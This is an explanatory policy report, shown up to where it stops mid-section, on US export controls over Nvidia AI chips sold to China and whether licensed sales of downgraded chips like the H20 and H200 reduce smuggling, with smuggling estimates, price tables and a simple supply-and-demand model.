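# Licensed Sales of Downgraded AI Chips to China as a Substitute for Anti-Smuggling Enforcement

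## Which AI chips may be sold to China, and how have the rules changed?

Since October 2022 the United States has barred exports of its most powerful AI chips to China. For much of that time Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, could still sell Chinese customers a weaker chip. Since January 2026 US policy has also let the government license sales of the H200, a much stronger chip that is now two generations behind Nvidia's best. Meanwhile, smugglers have brought banned chips into China. Some supporters of legal sales argue that they also reduce smuggling, because a company that can buy a good chip legally has less reason to buy a smuggled one. If they are right, licensed sales might replace some enforcement. Critics answer that the legal chips mostly add to the smuggled ones rather than replace them, and that selling them makes the ban harder to enforce.

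### What the rules measure

An AI chip is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor first developed for computer graphics. Training and running a neural network consist largely of multiplying large grids of numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that GPUs suit this work because they carry out the same instruction on many pieces of data at once. Using shorter numbers, such as 8-bit ones, makes the calculations faster but less precise. A chip's 8-bit operations per second are a common measure of compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models.

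A chip's performance depends on its memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth as well as how fast it does arithmetic. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the processor and the memory next to it, which holds a model's parameters, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours, which matters when thousands of chips train one model together. A designer can reduce any of these speeds without changing the others, and Nvidia has done so repeatedly in response to the controls.

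The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, measures a chip's processing power by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2023, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, by the law firm Wiley, without a density limit a buyer could combine many small, permitted chips to match one restricted chip.

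The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) places a data-centre chip under the strictest control if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. For a band of chips below those thresholds, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, a seller must notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer before exporting to China.

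The table gives Nvidia's published peak speeds, rounded. The last column converts 8-bit speed into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the 8-bit speed of an H100.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 624 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
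| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| B200 | about 4,500 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| B300 | about 4,500 | 8.0 | 2.3 |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's computing power but more memory bandwidth, so how good it is depends on the work it is used for.

Training feeds a chip thousands of words at a time, so each parameter fetched from memory is used in thousands of multiplications. Training speed therefore depends on arithmetic, which the H20 does slowly. Running a finished model, called inference, depends more on memory speed. A chatbot writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the chip has to read the model from memory again for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read it about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 generates text faster for a single user. The H20's arithmetic units could handle some 2,000 tokens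 a second, so they are idle most of the time.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. The H20's memory bandwidth is also 20 percent higher, so the estimate fits best where memory is the bottleneck. An operator who serves many users each time the chip reads the model from memory, or who feeds the model long documents, depends more on arithmetic speed and benefits less from an H20. But memory is a common and growing bottleneck. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double.

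Developers also use inference to build models. They use it to generate training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. A count in H100e doesn't reflect the H20's usefulness for this work, because it measures only the chip's arithmetic performance.

### From the A800 to the H200

The controls of 7 October 2022 applied to a chip only if it had both a score of at least 4,800 on the measure later called TPP and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia kept its chips' processing performance and reduced their interconnect speed. The A800 was an A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, with the interconnect reduced to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with the same reduction. Neither needed a licence. Chinese developers lost some efficiency in large clusters but otherwise had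 close to the best hardware on the market. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models surprised American policymakers in early 2025, trained them largely on H800s and H20s, according to IFP.

BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023, when it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that it was dropping interconnect as a test and adding performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to any company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there, wherever the chips were going. By then, the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months, by IFP's count.

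BIS described the density test as a way to pre-empt future workarounds, but within months Nvidia had a workaround ready, the H20. The chip has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the notification band begins for a chip of its kind. Dividing that TPP by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, just under the 3.2 at which the rules would have covered it despite its lower TPP. Nvidia also increased the memory bandwidth, which was not among the tests.

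By April 2025 there were roughly a million H20s in China, and IFP reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million for more than $16 billion. That order amounts to about 195,000 H100e, but its memory bandwidth matches that of some 1.5 million H100s. IFP urged BIS to stop the shipments, arguing that the buyers would probably put the chips into supercomputers, a use the rules already forbade. The same month the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice halted sales.

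The halt lasted three months. In July 2025, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The first licences followed in August, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the revenue.

The larger change came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to approved Chinese customers. The government would take a 25 percent fee, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. BIS issued a new licensing rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications for such chips under a "presumption of denial", meaning that exporters should expect a refusal. Under the new rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS decides case by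 case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided that the exporter meets conditions on supply, security and testing.

Those ceilings are just above the scores of AMD's MI325X, about 20,900 and 6,000. The H200 falls well below both. The B200 and B300, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, exceed both and remain barred. The relaxed policy covers only direct shipments from the United States to China. Re-exports from third countries and sales to Chinese companies' sites outside China remain under the presumption of denial.

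Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that raising the limit on sales to China from the H20 to the H200 could shrink the performance gap between controlled chips and permitted ones from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. These multiples match the chips' TPP scores, and the B300 scores about 56,000 because of its 4-bit speed. For 8-bit work, the change narrows the gap from about 15-fold to 2.3-fold.

As of December 2026, the January rule still stands, but Nvidia, its main beneficiary, is not using it. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In its forecast for the following quarter, the company assumes no revenue from data-centre compute in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*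 (2026).

BIS has also restricted remote access, which had long let Chinese companies rent time on the best chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026 an exporter has needed a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of that date. The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, because BIS sees a risk that chips sold there will be diverted elsewhere.

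### What counts as smuggling

Smuggling here means moving controlled chips into China in breach of US export law. It often begins with a lawful sale. A manufacturer sells chips to a server maker, which sells them to a distributor or a data-centre company in a country where they are allowed. Diversion occurs when someone along this chain redirects the chips to a buyer who could not have obtained a licence. Those responsible are mostly middlemen: traders, server resellers, and companies that exist mainly to hide the real customer. American lawmakers have raised concerns about intermediaries in Southeast Asia (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

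Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, which Mollman covers, that people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Both statements can be true, because an exporter can check its own customers and still know little about the buyers they resell to.

US export controls cover the original export, any re-export from a third country and even a transfer between two parties inside China, but Chinese police and courts do not enforce them. China also has no law against buying a chip merely because the US has restricted its export. An importer who hides a shipment from Chinese customs may break Chinese law, but a final buyer who gets a server from a dealer in Shenzhen generally does not.

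US enforcement therefore has to act mostly before a chip reaches China, against exporters and intermediaries within reach of American or allied authorities. It can make smuggled chips scarcer and more expensive, but it has little influence over the people who want them. The main attraction of licensed sales is that they influence those people directly by offering them an alternative.

### Replacing enforcement or easing it

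People who link legal sales to smuggling may be making either of two claims, one of which needs much more evidence than the other.

One claim is that licences can replace enforcement. If Chinese companies can buy a decent chip legally, the argument goes, smuggling will dwindle, and the United States can cut back on inspections, investigations and prosecutions without more banned chips getting through. As the table above shows, buyers who would have smuggled in H100s or H200s can openly buy an equal or better chip under a licence, but the best legal option for those who want B300s has less than half the 8-bit speed. For licences to replace enforcement, most buyers who want B300s would have to settle for the weaker chip, and keep settling for it as each new Nvidia generation widens the gap.

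The more modest claim is that licences can ease enforcement. Investigators would keep their powers and budgets but have fewer smuggled chips to chase, because some customers would have left the black market. This requires only that a fair number of buyers switch to licensed chips, and it could be true even if smuggling of Blackwell chips continued unchanged. But the policy as a whole could still make matters worse from Washington's point of view, because every licensed chip adds to China's computing power and it might take a great many of them to reduce smuggling modestly.

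## Why might legal sales reduce smuggling?

Licensed sales can replace enforcement, or make it easier, only if some buyers who would have paid for smuggled chips buy licensed ones instead. However, the officials who reopened the Chinese market mostly defended the sales on other grounds.

### Who makes the argument

When the government let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks said the sales would blunt Huawei's efforts to win more of the world market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Huawei's Ascend chips are Nvidia's main competition in China. A month earlier, Sacks had played down the risk of smuggling, as Alper reported in *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (2025). He told an Amazon conference that people talk as though someone could carry the chips off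 in a briefcase, but they come in racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons. He said it is easy to check that the racks are where they should be. Given that view, he had little reason to promote legal sales as a way to reduce smuggling.

The White House's case for selling the H200 that December was similar. *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti 2025) reports that officials wanted to slow Huawei down and keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. They planned a succession of licences that would keep approved buyers about 18 months behind the best chips, which they thought was close enough to keep the buyers "hooked". *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, by the Washington think tank ITIF, supports the sales for much the same reasons and doesn't mention smuggling. Reducing smuggling also wasn't among the reasons to sell that Jordan Schneider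 listed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, an August 2025 discussion with the analysts Lennart Heim and Chris Miller.

Nvidia has tended to play down the black market. In July 2025 it told Reuters that building data centres with smuggled chips was technically and financially inefficient, because it provides service and support only for authorised products (The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs* carried the statement). In October 2026, after B300s turned up in the network of the state-owned carrier China Telecom, the company called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. If smuggling were that small, legal sales would have little of it to displace. By December the company's tone had changed. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026)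 told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone and asked industry and government to work together, but he did not propose legal sales as a remedy.

The argument that legal sales reduce smuggling is mostly an inference, and the best support for it comes from reports on the Chinese market. Demand for smuggled B200s rose sharply after the H20 ban of April 2025 and eased once Nvidia announced that licences were coming, although some buyers still wanted the B200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. In early 2026, when Chinese customs officers were holding H200s at the border, companies considered paying more for smuggled ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. Both articles relay other newspapers' reporting, and neither gives the number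 of chips smuggled, but they suggest that at least some buyers treat the legal and illegal markets as alternatives.

### Which buyers could switch

China's largest technology companies have the most money to spend on chips, but they also have the most to lose from American sanctions. The Reuters reporters Pan, Mo and Chen found in April 2026 that many Chinese technology companies avoided holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for that reason. Licensed chips would therefore seldom replace smuggled chips that these companies own, but could replace smuggled chips that they rent. *倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300"), in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志 (Caijing), describes a private data centre in Guizhou province with about 512 H200 servers, 128 H100 servers and 64 B300 servers, all rented to one large internet company. The B300 has never been open to licensed sale in China, so smugglers almost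 certainly brought in at least those 64. The tenant might rent fewer machines like these if it could install licensed H200s in its own buildings.

Data-centre operators of this kind are probably the buyers who matter most to the argument. Quartz reported plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at some three dozen sites in China's western deserts. An operator cares about the rent a chip earns relative to its cost, so it would accept a licensed H200 if its tenants did. But the exporter's licence application would have to tell BIS who the operator was and how it planned to use the chips. That is awkward for a business that attracts tenants partly by letting them use hardware without having their names attached to it.

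Small firms need only a few chips, and many would be content with an H20 or H200. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* describes a rush for the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card whose large memory appeals to AI start-ups. Its price in China rose from around 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 within months. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops that salvage parts from dead boards of banned chips. But a licensing system built around vetted customers suits large orders, so a start-up that wants one server may still find it quicker to buy from a dealer in Shenzhen. It would gain more from licensed sales if a large cloud company bought the chips and rented them out by the hour.

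Military buyers and organisations on the Entity List cannot expect approval to buy licensed chips, and neither can some of the foreigners who shop in China. The Entity List is the US list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that one Shenzhen vendor claims to have Russian and Iranian customers. A licensed chip can reach any of these buyers only if someone diverts it. They may benefit when other buyers leave the black market, because they face less competition for the remaining smuggled chips. Legal sales could therefore reduce smuggling overall while making chips cheaper for the customers Washington most wants to stop.

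### What makes a licensed chip a good substitute

How many buyers switch to legal chips depends first on how much worse those chips are. A company that mainly serves chatbots might accept an H20, but one that wanted to train a large model would keep looking for a better chip. DIGITIMES reported that demand for the B200, H100 and H200 stayed strong after the United States eased its rules on the H20.

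The H200 would satisfy many more of those customers, since it is at least as good as two of the three chips they were seeking. There is some evidence that buyers settle for older Nvidia hardware when they have to. During a shortage in June 2026, they bid up the price of five-year-old A100 servers, according to James (2026), *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

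A legal purchase is also safer. In a September 2026 contract that Caijing saw, a seller promised to deliver B300 servers within four to eight weeks at 10.3 million yuan each. The penalty was 5 percent for late delivery and 30 percent for selling the machines to someone else. A broker explained that even 30 percent may not deter a seller. If the agreed price is 7 million yuan and the market price rises to 13 million before delivery, the seller can break the contract, pay 2.1 million in penalties and still make 3.9 million more by selling to another buyer. A court may do little to help the original buyer because the goods are smuggled, and officials in a transit country may seize the server before it reaches China. With a licensed server, the buyer gets an enforceable contract and Nvidia's support when something breaks.

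These advantages matter only if there are enough licensed chips to buy. IFP estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, or about one million H100e, provided that the sales don't reduce supply to American customers. Yet officials told Albergotti that Chinese cloud companies would not threaten American ones, partly because the number of H200s would be too low to matter. If the shipments are too small to help Chinese companies compete abroad, they are probably too small to satisfy smugglers' customers. Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong by July 2026.

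Buyers must also believe that the supply will last. Heim pointed out on ChinaTalk that Chinese companies were buying Huawei chips as a hedge because they didn't know when Washington would cut them off again. A company with the same worry has reason to keep its smuggling contacts. It may also stockpile licensed chips while it can, which adds to China's compute without taking any business from the black market.

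Beijing can close the legal channel too. It told companies to stop buying H20s, citing security concerns, according to Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. The White House plan for continuing licences would address only the risk that Washington closes the channel.

### What a unit of compute costs

On 30 April 2026, a smuggled B300 server sold in China for about 7 million yuan ($1 million), against a US list price of around $550,000, according to The Next Web (2026). The black-market premium was about 82 percent. The server holds eight chips of about 2.3 H100e each, or 18.2 H100e in all.

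For the H200, the example assumes a price of $300,000 for an eight-chip server, because Nvidia doesn't publish what licensed Chinese buyers pay. It also assumes the buyer covers the whole 25 percent payment to the US government. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) describes this as possible, since chips were scarce enough for Nvidia to raise its prices. The server then costs $375,000 and supplies 8 H100e.

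| Eight-chip server | Price | H100e | Cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200, including the 25 percent payment | $375,000 (assumed) | 8 | about $47,000 |
| Smuggled B300 in China, 30 April 2026 | $1,000,000 | 18.2 | about $55,000 |
| B300 at its US list price | $550,000 | 18.2 | about $30,000 |

On these figures, the licensed chip is about 15 percent cheaper per unit of arithmetic performance and about 37 percent cheaper per unit of memory bandwidth. The larger saving on bandwidth means it would appeal most to companies that run models rather than train them.

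The last row of the table matters most for the argument. Without a black-market premium, the B300 would be a much better buy than the H200, because Nvidia's newer chips give more compute per dollar. Under these assumptions, the licensed H200 is cheaper per H100e only when a smuggled B300 server costs more than about $850,000, a premium of about 55 percent. In late 2025 the server cost around 4 million yuan, less than $600,000, so smuggled compute was cheaper than licensed compute would have been. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that sellers were asking up to $3.4 million by November 2026. At that price, the licensed H200 was far cheaper per H100e.

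Enforcement makes the licensed chip more attractive, as does anything else that makes smuggling more expensive. If the government cut back enforcement because licences seemed to be working, the premium on smuggled chips would probably shrink, and some buyers would return to the black market.

### From a lost customer to less smuggling

When a buyer switches to a licensed chip, the dealer selling smuggled chips looks for another customer and accepts less if nobody will pay the old price. The lower price reduces what smugglers can pay the people who help them. An employee of a chip-services company described the business to Caijing as using money to pave the road. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over a scheme that allegedly needed a company to pose as the final user, insiders at two suppliers, a second company to advance the money and a third in Japan to receive the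 goods. Smuggling falls if the lower price means some schemes like this are no longer worth the cost and risk.

A textbook model of supply and demand shows how much this might achieve. The displacement rate is the amount of smuggled compute that disappears for each unit sold legally. For small changes it is roughly

displacement rate = s × eS / (eS + eD)

Here s is the share of licensed compute that goes to buyers who would otherwise have bought the same amount from smugglers. The rest might replace Huawei chips, capacity rented abroad, or nothing. When the price falls by 1 percent, smugglers cut deliveries by eS percent and the remaining buyers increase their purchases by eD percent. For illustration, if s is 0.4 and eS and eD are both 1, the displacement rate is 0.2. Licensed sales of 100,000 H100e would then reduce smuggling by 20,000 H100e and leave China with 80,000 H100e more than before,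 minus any Huawei chips or other supply that the licensed chips replaced.

In the model, licensed sales and enforcement can both reduce smuggling, but licensed sales lower the black-market price while enforcement raises it. Changes in that price can therefore help distinguish their effects.

| Cause, if nothing else changes | Black-market price | Quantity smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sales draw buyers away | Falls | Falls |
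| Enforcement cuts supply | Rises | Falls |
| Chinese demand for compute grows | Rises | Rises |
| Buyers simply add legal chips to smuggled ones | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The test must be applied carefully because several causes can act at once. According to James, the June 2026 shortage came when a crackdown on smuggling coincided with a Chinese customs freeze on legal chips, and either could have raised prices. Many published prices are also only asking prices. One broker whom Caijing followed spent two months looking for a B300 server to sell and never closed a deal. Quantities are even harder to observe, so a falling price alone can't show that smuggling has declined.

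### Is demand unlimited?

The main objection to this argument is that Chinese companies want far more compute than they can get from all sources combined. If so, when one buyer leaves the black market, another takes its place, and smugglers sell as much as before. In the formula, eD is then very large and the displacement rate is close to zero. The rate is also zero if smugglers already sell every chip they can obtain and would keep doing so at a lower price. In that case, legal sales would reduce smugglers' profits without reducing the number of chips they deliver.

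The dealers' accounts partly support the objection. The co-owner of the Guizhou data centre told Caijing that her greatest regret was not buying more Nvidia servers while they were cheap, and that she now had to beg for stock. Prices for the B300 more than doubled between April and October 2026, and many buyers were still looking for one.

One reply is that Chinese buyers have finite budgets, so money they spend on licensed chips is not available for smuggled ones. Schneider noted on ChinaTalk that the roughly $15 billion a year Nvidia hoped to earn from the H20 would be a large part of Chinese cloud companies' total investment, though small next to Google's or Meta's. TechInsights put Chinese demand at $40–50 billion in December 2025. At the $47,000 per chip assumed above, the million H200s in IFP's estimate would cost about $47 billion, which might absorb nearly all of that demand. A few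 tens of thousands would absorb only a small part of it, and demand may have grown a good deal since TechInsights made its estimate.

Electricity is a weaker limit. Licensed chips take up power and space that smuggled chips could have used, but ITIF expects China's new power generation and transmission capacity to exceed its data centres' needs. If that is right, most operators who can afford both kinds of chip will be able to power both.

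## Did smuggling rise and fall with legal supply between 2022 and 2025?

Between October 2023 and July 2025, Washington banned the H800, stopped sales of the H20 and then allowed H20 sales to resume. If Chinese buyers treat legal and smuggled chips as alternatives, smuggling should have grown after each ban and shrunk after the reversal. The published estimates broadly fit that pattern, but they are very uncertain, and several other causes pushed smuggling in the same direction at the same time.

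### The year of the H800

While the A800 and H800 were legal, Chinese companies had little reason to look for other chips. The two were only 10 to 30 percent behind the versions sold elsewhere, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Together, these equal about 155,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

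Some smuggling still occurred. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, published two weeks before the H800 ban, Grunewald and Aird (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, with a 95 percent interval of 25 to 5,000. They had little evidence. Vendors had told Reuters that small numbers of A100s were easy to get, and a video on Chinese social media showed someone with four H100s. Grunewald and Aird thought a general chip shortage caused most of this smuggling, and guessed that there would have been almost none if there had been enough A800s and H800s to meet demand.

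CSIS, another Washington think tank, reaches much the same view in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Citing reporting by The Information, it says there was "effectively no demand" for large-scale smuggling while the two chips were on sale. Industry sources told CSIS that large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024, within months of the ban.

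The timing is good evidence for substitution. Grunewald and Aird also predicted that smuggling would grow as the gap between legal and banned chips widened, which is better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards. But they thought that even a determined effort would bring in about 5,500 chips in 2025, and later estimates for that year are around 40 to 50 times higher. Either the gap mattered more than they thought or something else was also driving smuggling.

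Several factors may explain the low smuggling figure for 2023. Nvidia began shipping the H100 only in October 2022, so smugglers had few to divert in 2023, when customers everywhere were short of chips. Chinese companies also still had A100s imported before the controls, between 40,000 and 200,000 by the estimates Grunewald and Aird collected. Smuggling networks take time to build. The big newspaper investigations came out in 2024, so the low figure may also partly reflect how few people were looking for smuggling before then.

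Many buyers couldn't get legal chips promptly in 2023, yet they did not turn to smugglers in large numbers, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) reports that prices for legal chips had risen dramatically and that new orders would take more than half a year to arrive. Perhaps buyers were willing to wait for an H800, or perhaps smugglers had nothing to sell them.

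### How researchers estimate smuggling

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips, so researchers have to estimate the total by extrapolating from reported cases. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Southeast Asian trade data and identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 45 servers at $300,000 each.

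Grunewald and Fist start by estimating how many chips dealers sell. A Wall Street Journal investigation in July 2024 found about 70 distributors in China openly advertising banned Nvidia chips, and Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own search of Chinese websites. They assume that the true number could be roughly half or double that, and that the average dealer sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers each selling just under 1,600 chips a year, or roughly 118,000 chips a year in total.

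The estimate also gives some weight to a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40 to 99 percent of them on to China. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown and calculates the total, producing a spread of possible outcomes. The median for 2024 is about 140,000 chips, and the plausible range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

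The least certain input is the number of chips sold per dealer. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist gathered suggest an average of about 200 a year, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 70 dealers would have sold only 14,000 chips. Their range extends higher because journalists had also documented single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. As a rough check, Grunewald and Fist found 132 online listings. The stock that sellers claimed in them implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though some of the listings were probably fake.

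*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines a dealer model of this kind with evidence from the export side. It counts about 282,000 H100e that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 90 percent of these come from two cases. In one, Supermicro employees allegedly diverted servers. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows that anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 went to China.

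It then corrects for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of diverted compute has come to light, so each known chip represents four. The assumed detection rate ranges from 10 to 80 percent, which means each known chip could represent as many as ten or little more than one. The export side gives a median of about 530,000 H100e through 2025, and the dealer side gives about 700,000. Combining the two produces the headline median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the compute in China.

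The table gives the estimates year by year. The intervals are 90 percent ones, except for 2023.

| Year | Estimate | Chips smuggled | H100e smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Grunewald and Aird | hundreds (25–5,000) | not given |
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
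| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

These studies are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI took its range for sales per dealer from Grunewald and Fist, and ChinaTalk modelled its simulation on theirs. A single piece of news can also change the estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

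Even so, the jump from 2023 to 2024 is probably real. Both 2024 intervals lie entirely above the 2023 interval, and reported deals grew from tens of chips at a time to hundreds or thousands. The rise from 2024 to 2025 is less certain because those intervals overlap heavily.

### More H20s and more smuggling

Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, according to a Reuters report that Grunewald and Fist cite. That is about 150,000 H100e, almost exactly the amount of compute sold legally in the year of the A800 and H800. Smuggling nevertheless grew from hundreds of chips to about 140,000.

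A plausible reason is that the quantity stayed the same while the quality fell sharply. An H20 has only 15 percent of an H800's arithmetic speed. Grunewald and Fist estimate that by 2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as good for training as the best legal one. Buyers who wanted to run models did far better in 2024 than before, because a million H20s have more than six times the combined memory bandwidth of all those A800s and H800s. Buyers training large models lost out, and smugglers brought in mostly H100s and H200s, the kind of chips those buyers needed.

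On this reading, the H20 could still have reduced smuggling. Without a million legal chips for inference, some of their buyers might have gone to dealers for H100s, and the 2024 total might have been higher. No estimate can show this, because none of the models has an input for legal supply in 2024. But smuggling was large that year despite large legal sales, so such sales alone are not enough to keep it small.

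Nvidia's sales to Singapore add little to the evidence that the H800 ban set off smuggling. Grunewald and Fist point out that these sales rose sharply soon after the ban and made up 18 percent of the company's revenue. But that figure counts invoices sent to Singapore, and CSIS notes that only 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from goods shipped there. Most of the hardware went somewhere else. Some may have gone on to China, but the figure doesn't show how much.

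Prices in 2024 suggest that smugglers had little trouble keeping up with demand. The median smuggled chip in the press reports cost about 1.3 times its list price. Renting a server with eight A100s cost about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, which relays a Financial Times report. (Many of those A100s had entered China legally before the controls, so the rental price says less about smuggling than the 30 percent premium does.)

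If the supply of smuggled chips could grow that much at a modest premium, it was probably very responsive to price. This means a high eS in the displacement rate formula, so a dealer who lost customers to legal chips would have cut deliveries rather than just prices. That favoured the displacement of smuggling by legal sales in 2024. But displacement also required a large share of buyers who wanted a smuggled chip and would accept the legal one instead, which the H20 seems to have lacked.

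### The H20 ban of April to July 2025

The three months in which the H20 was off the market are a clearer test, because the government removed a legal chip and then promised to bring it back. In July 2025, Wu and Olcott of the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had entered China in those three months. According to Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025), their report drew on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals.

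The most popular smuggled chip was the B200, which Chinese distributors had begun selling in May, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). A rack of eight had sold for more than 4 million yuan, but by July it cost 3 to 3.5 million, about 50 percent more than in the United States. If the American price hadn't changed, the earlier premium was around 85 percent or more. One distributor, Gate of the Era, had sold several hundred of these racks for nearly $400 million, as DIGITIMES also reported. Dealers told the Financial Times that sales "dropped noticeably" once Washington relaxed the ban.

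Under the price-and-quantity test, prices and sales should both fall when legal chips draw buyers away from smugglers. Both fell, but they may have fallen for different reasons.

Nvidia launched the B200 in December 2024, and it reached Chinese dealers in quantity only after the H20 ban began, so there is no earlier Chinese price to compare. A new chip's price tends to fall as supply grows, whether or not the H20 is on sale. American prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of Supermicro's servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone, and buyers must have ordered some of them before the ban in mid-April. The B200's arrival could therefore explain the lower price in July and much of the boom. It can't easily explain the drop in sales, since a growing supply at lower prices should have meant more sales.

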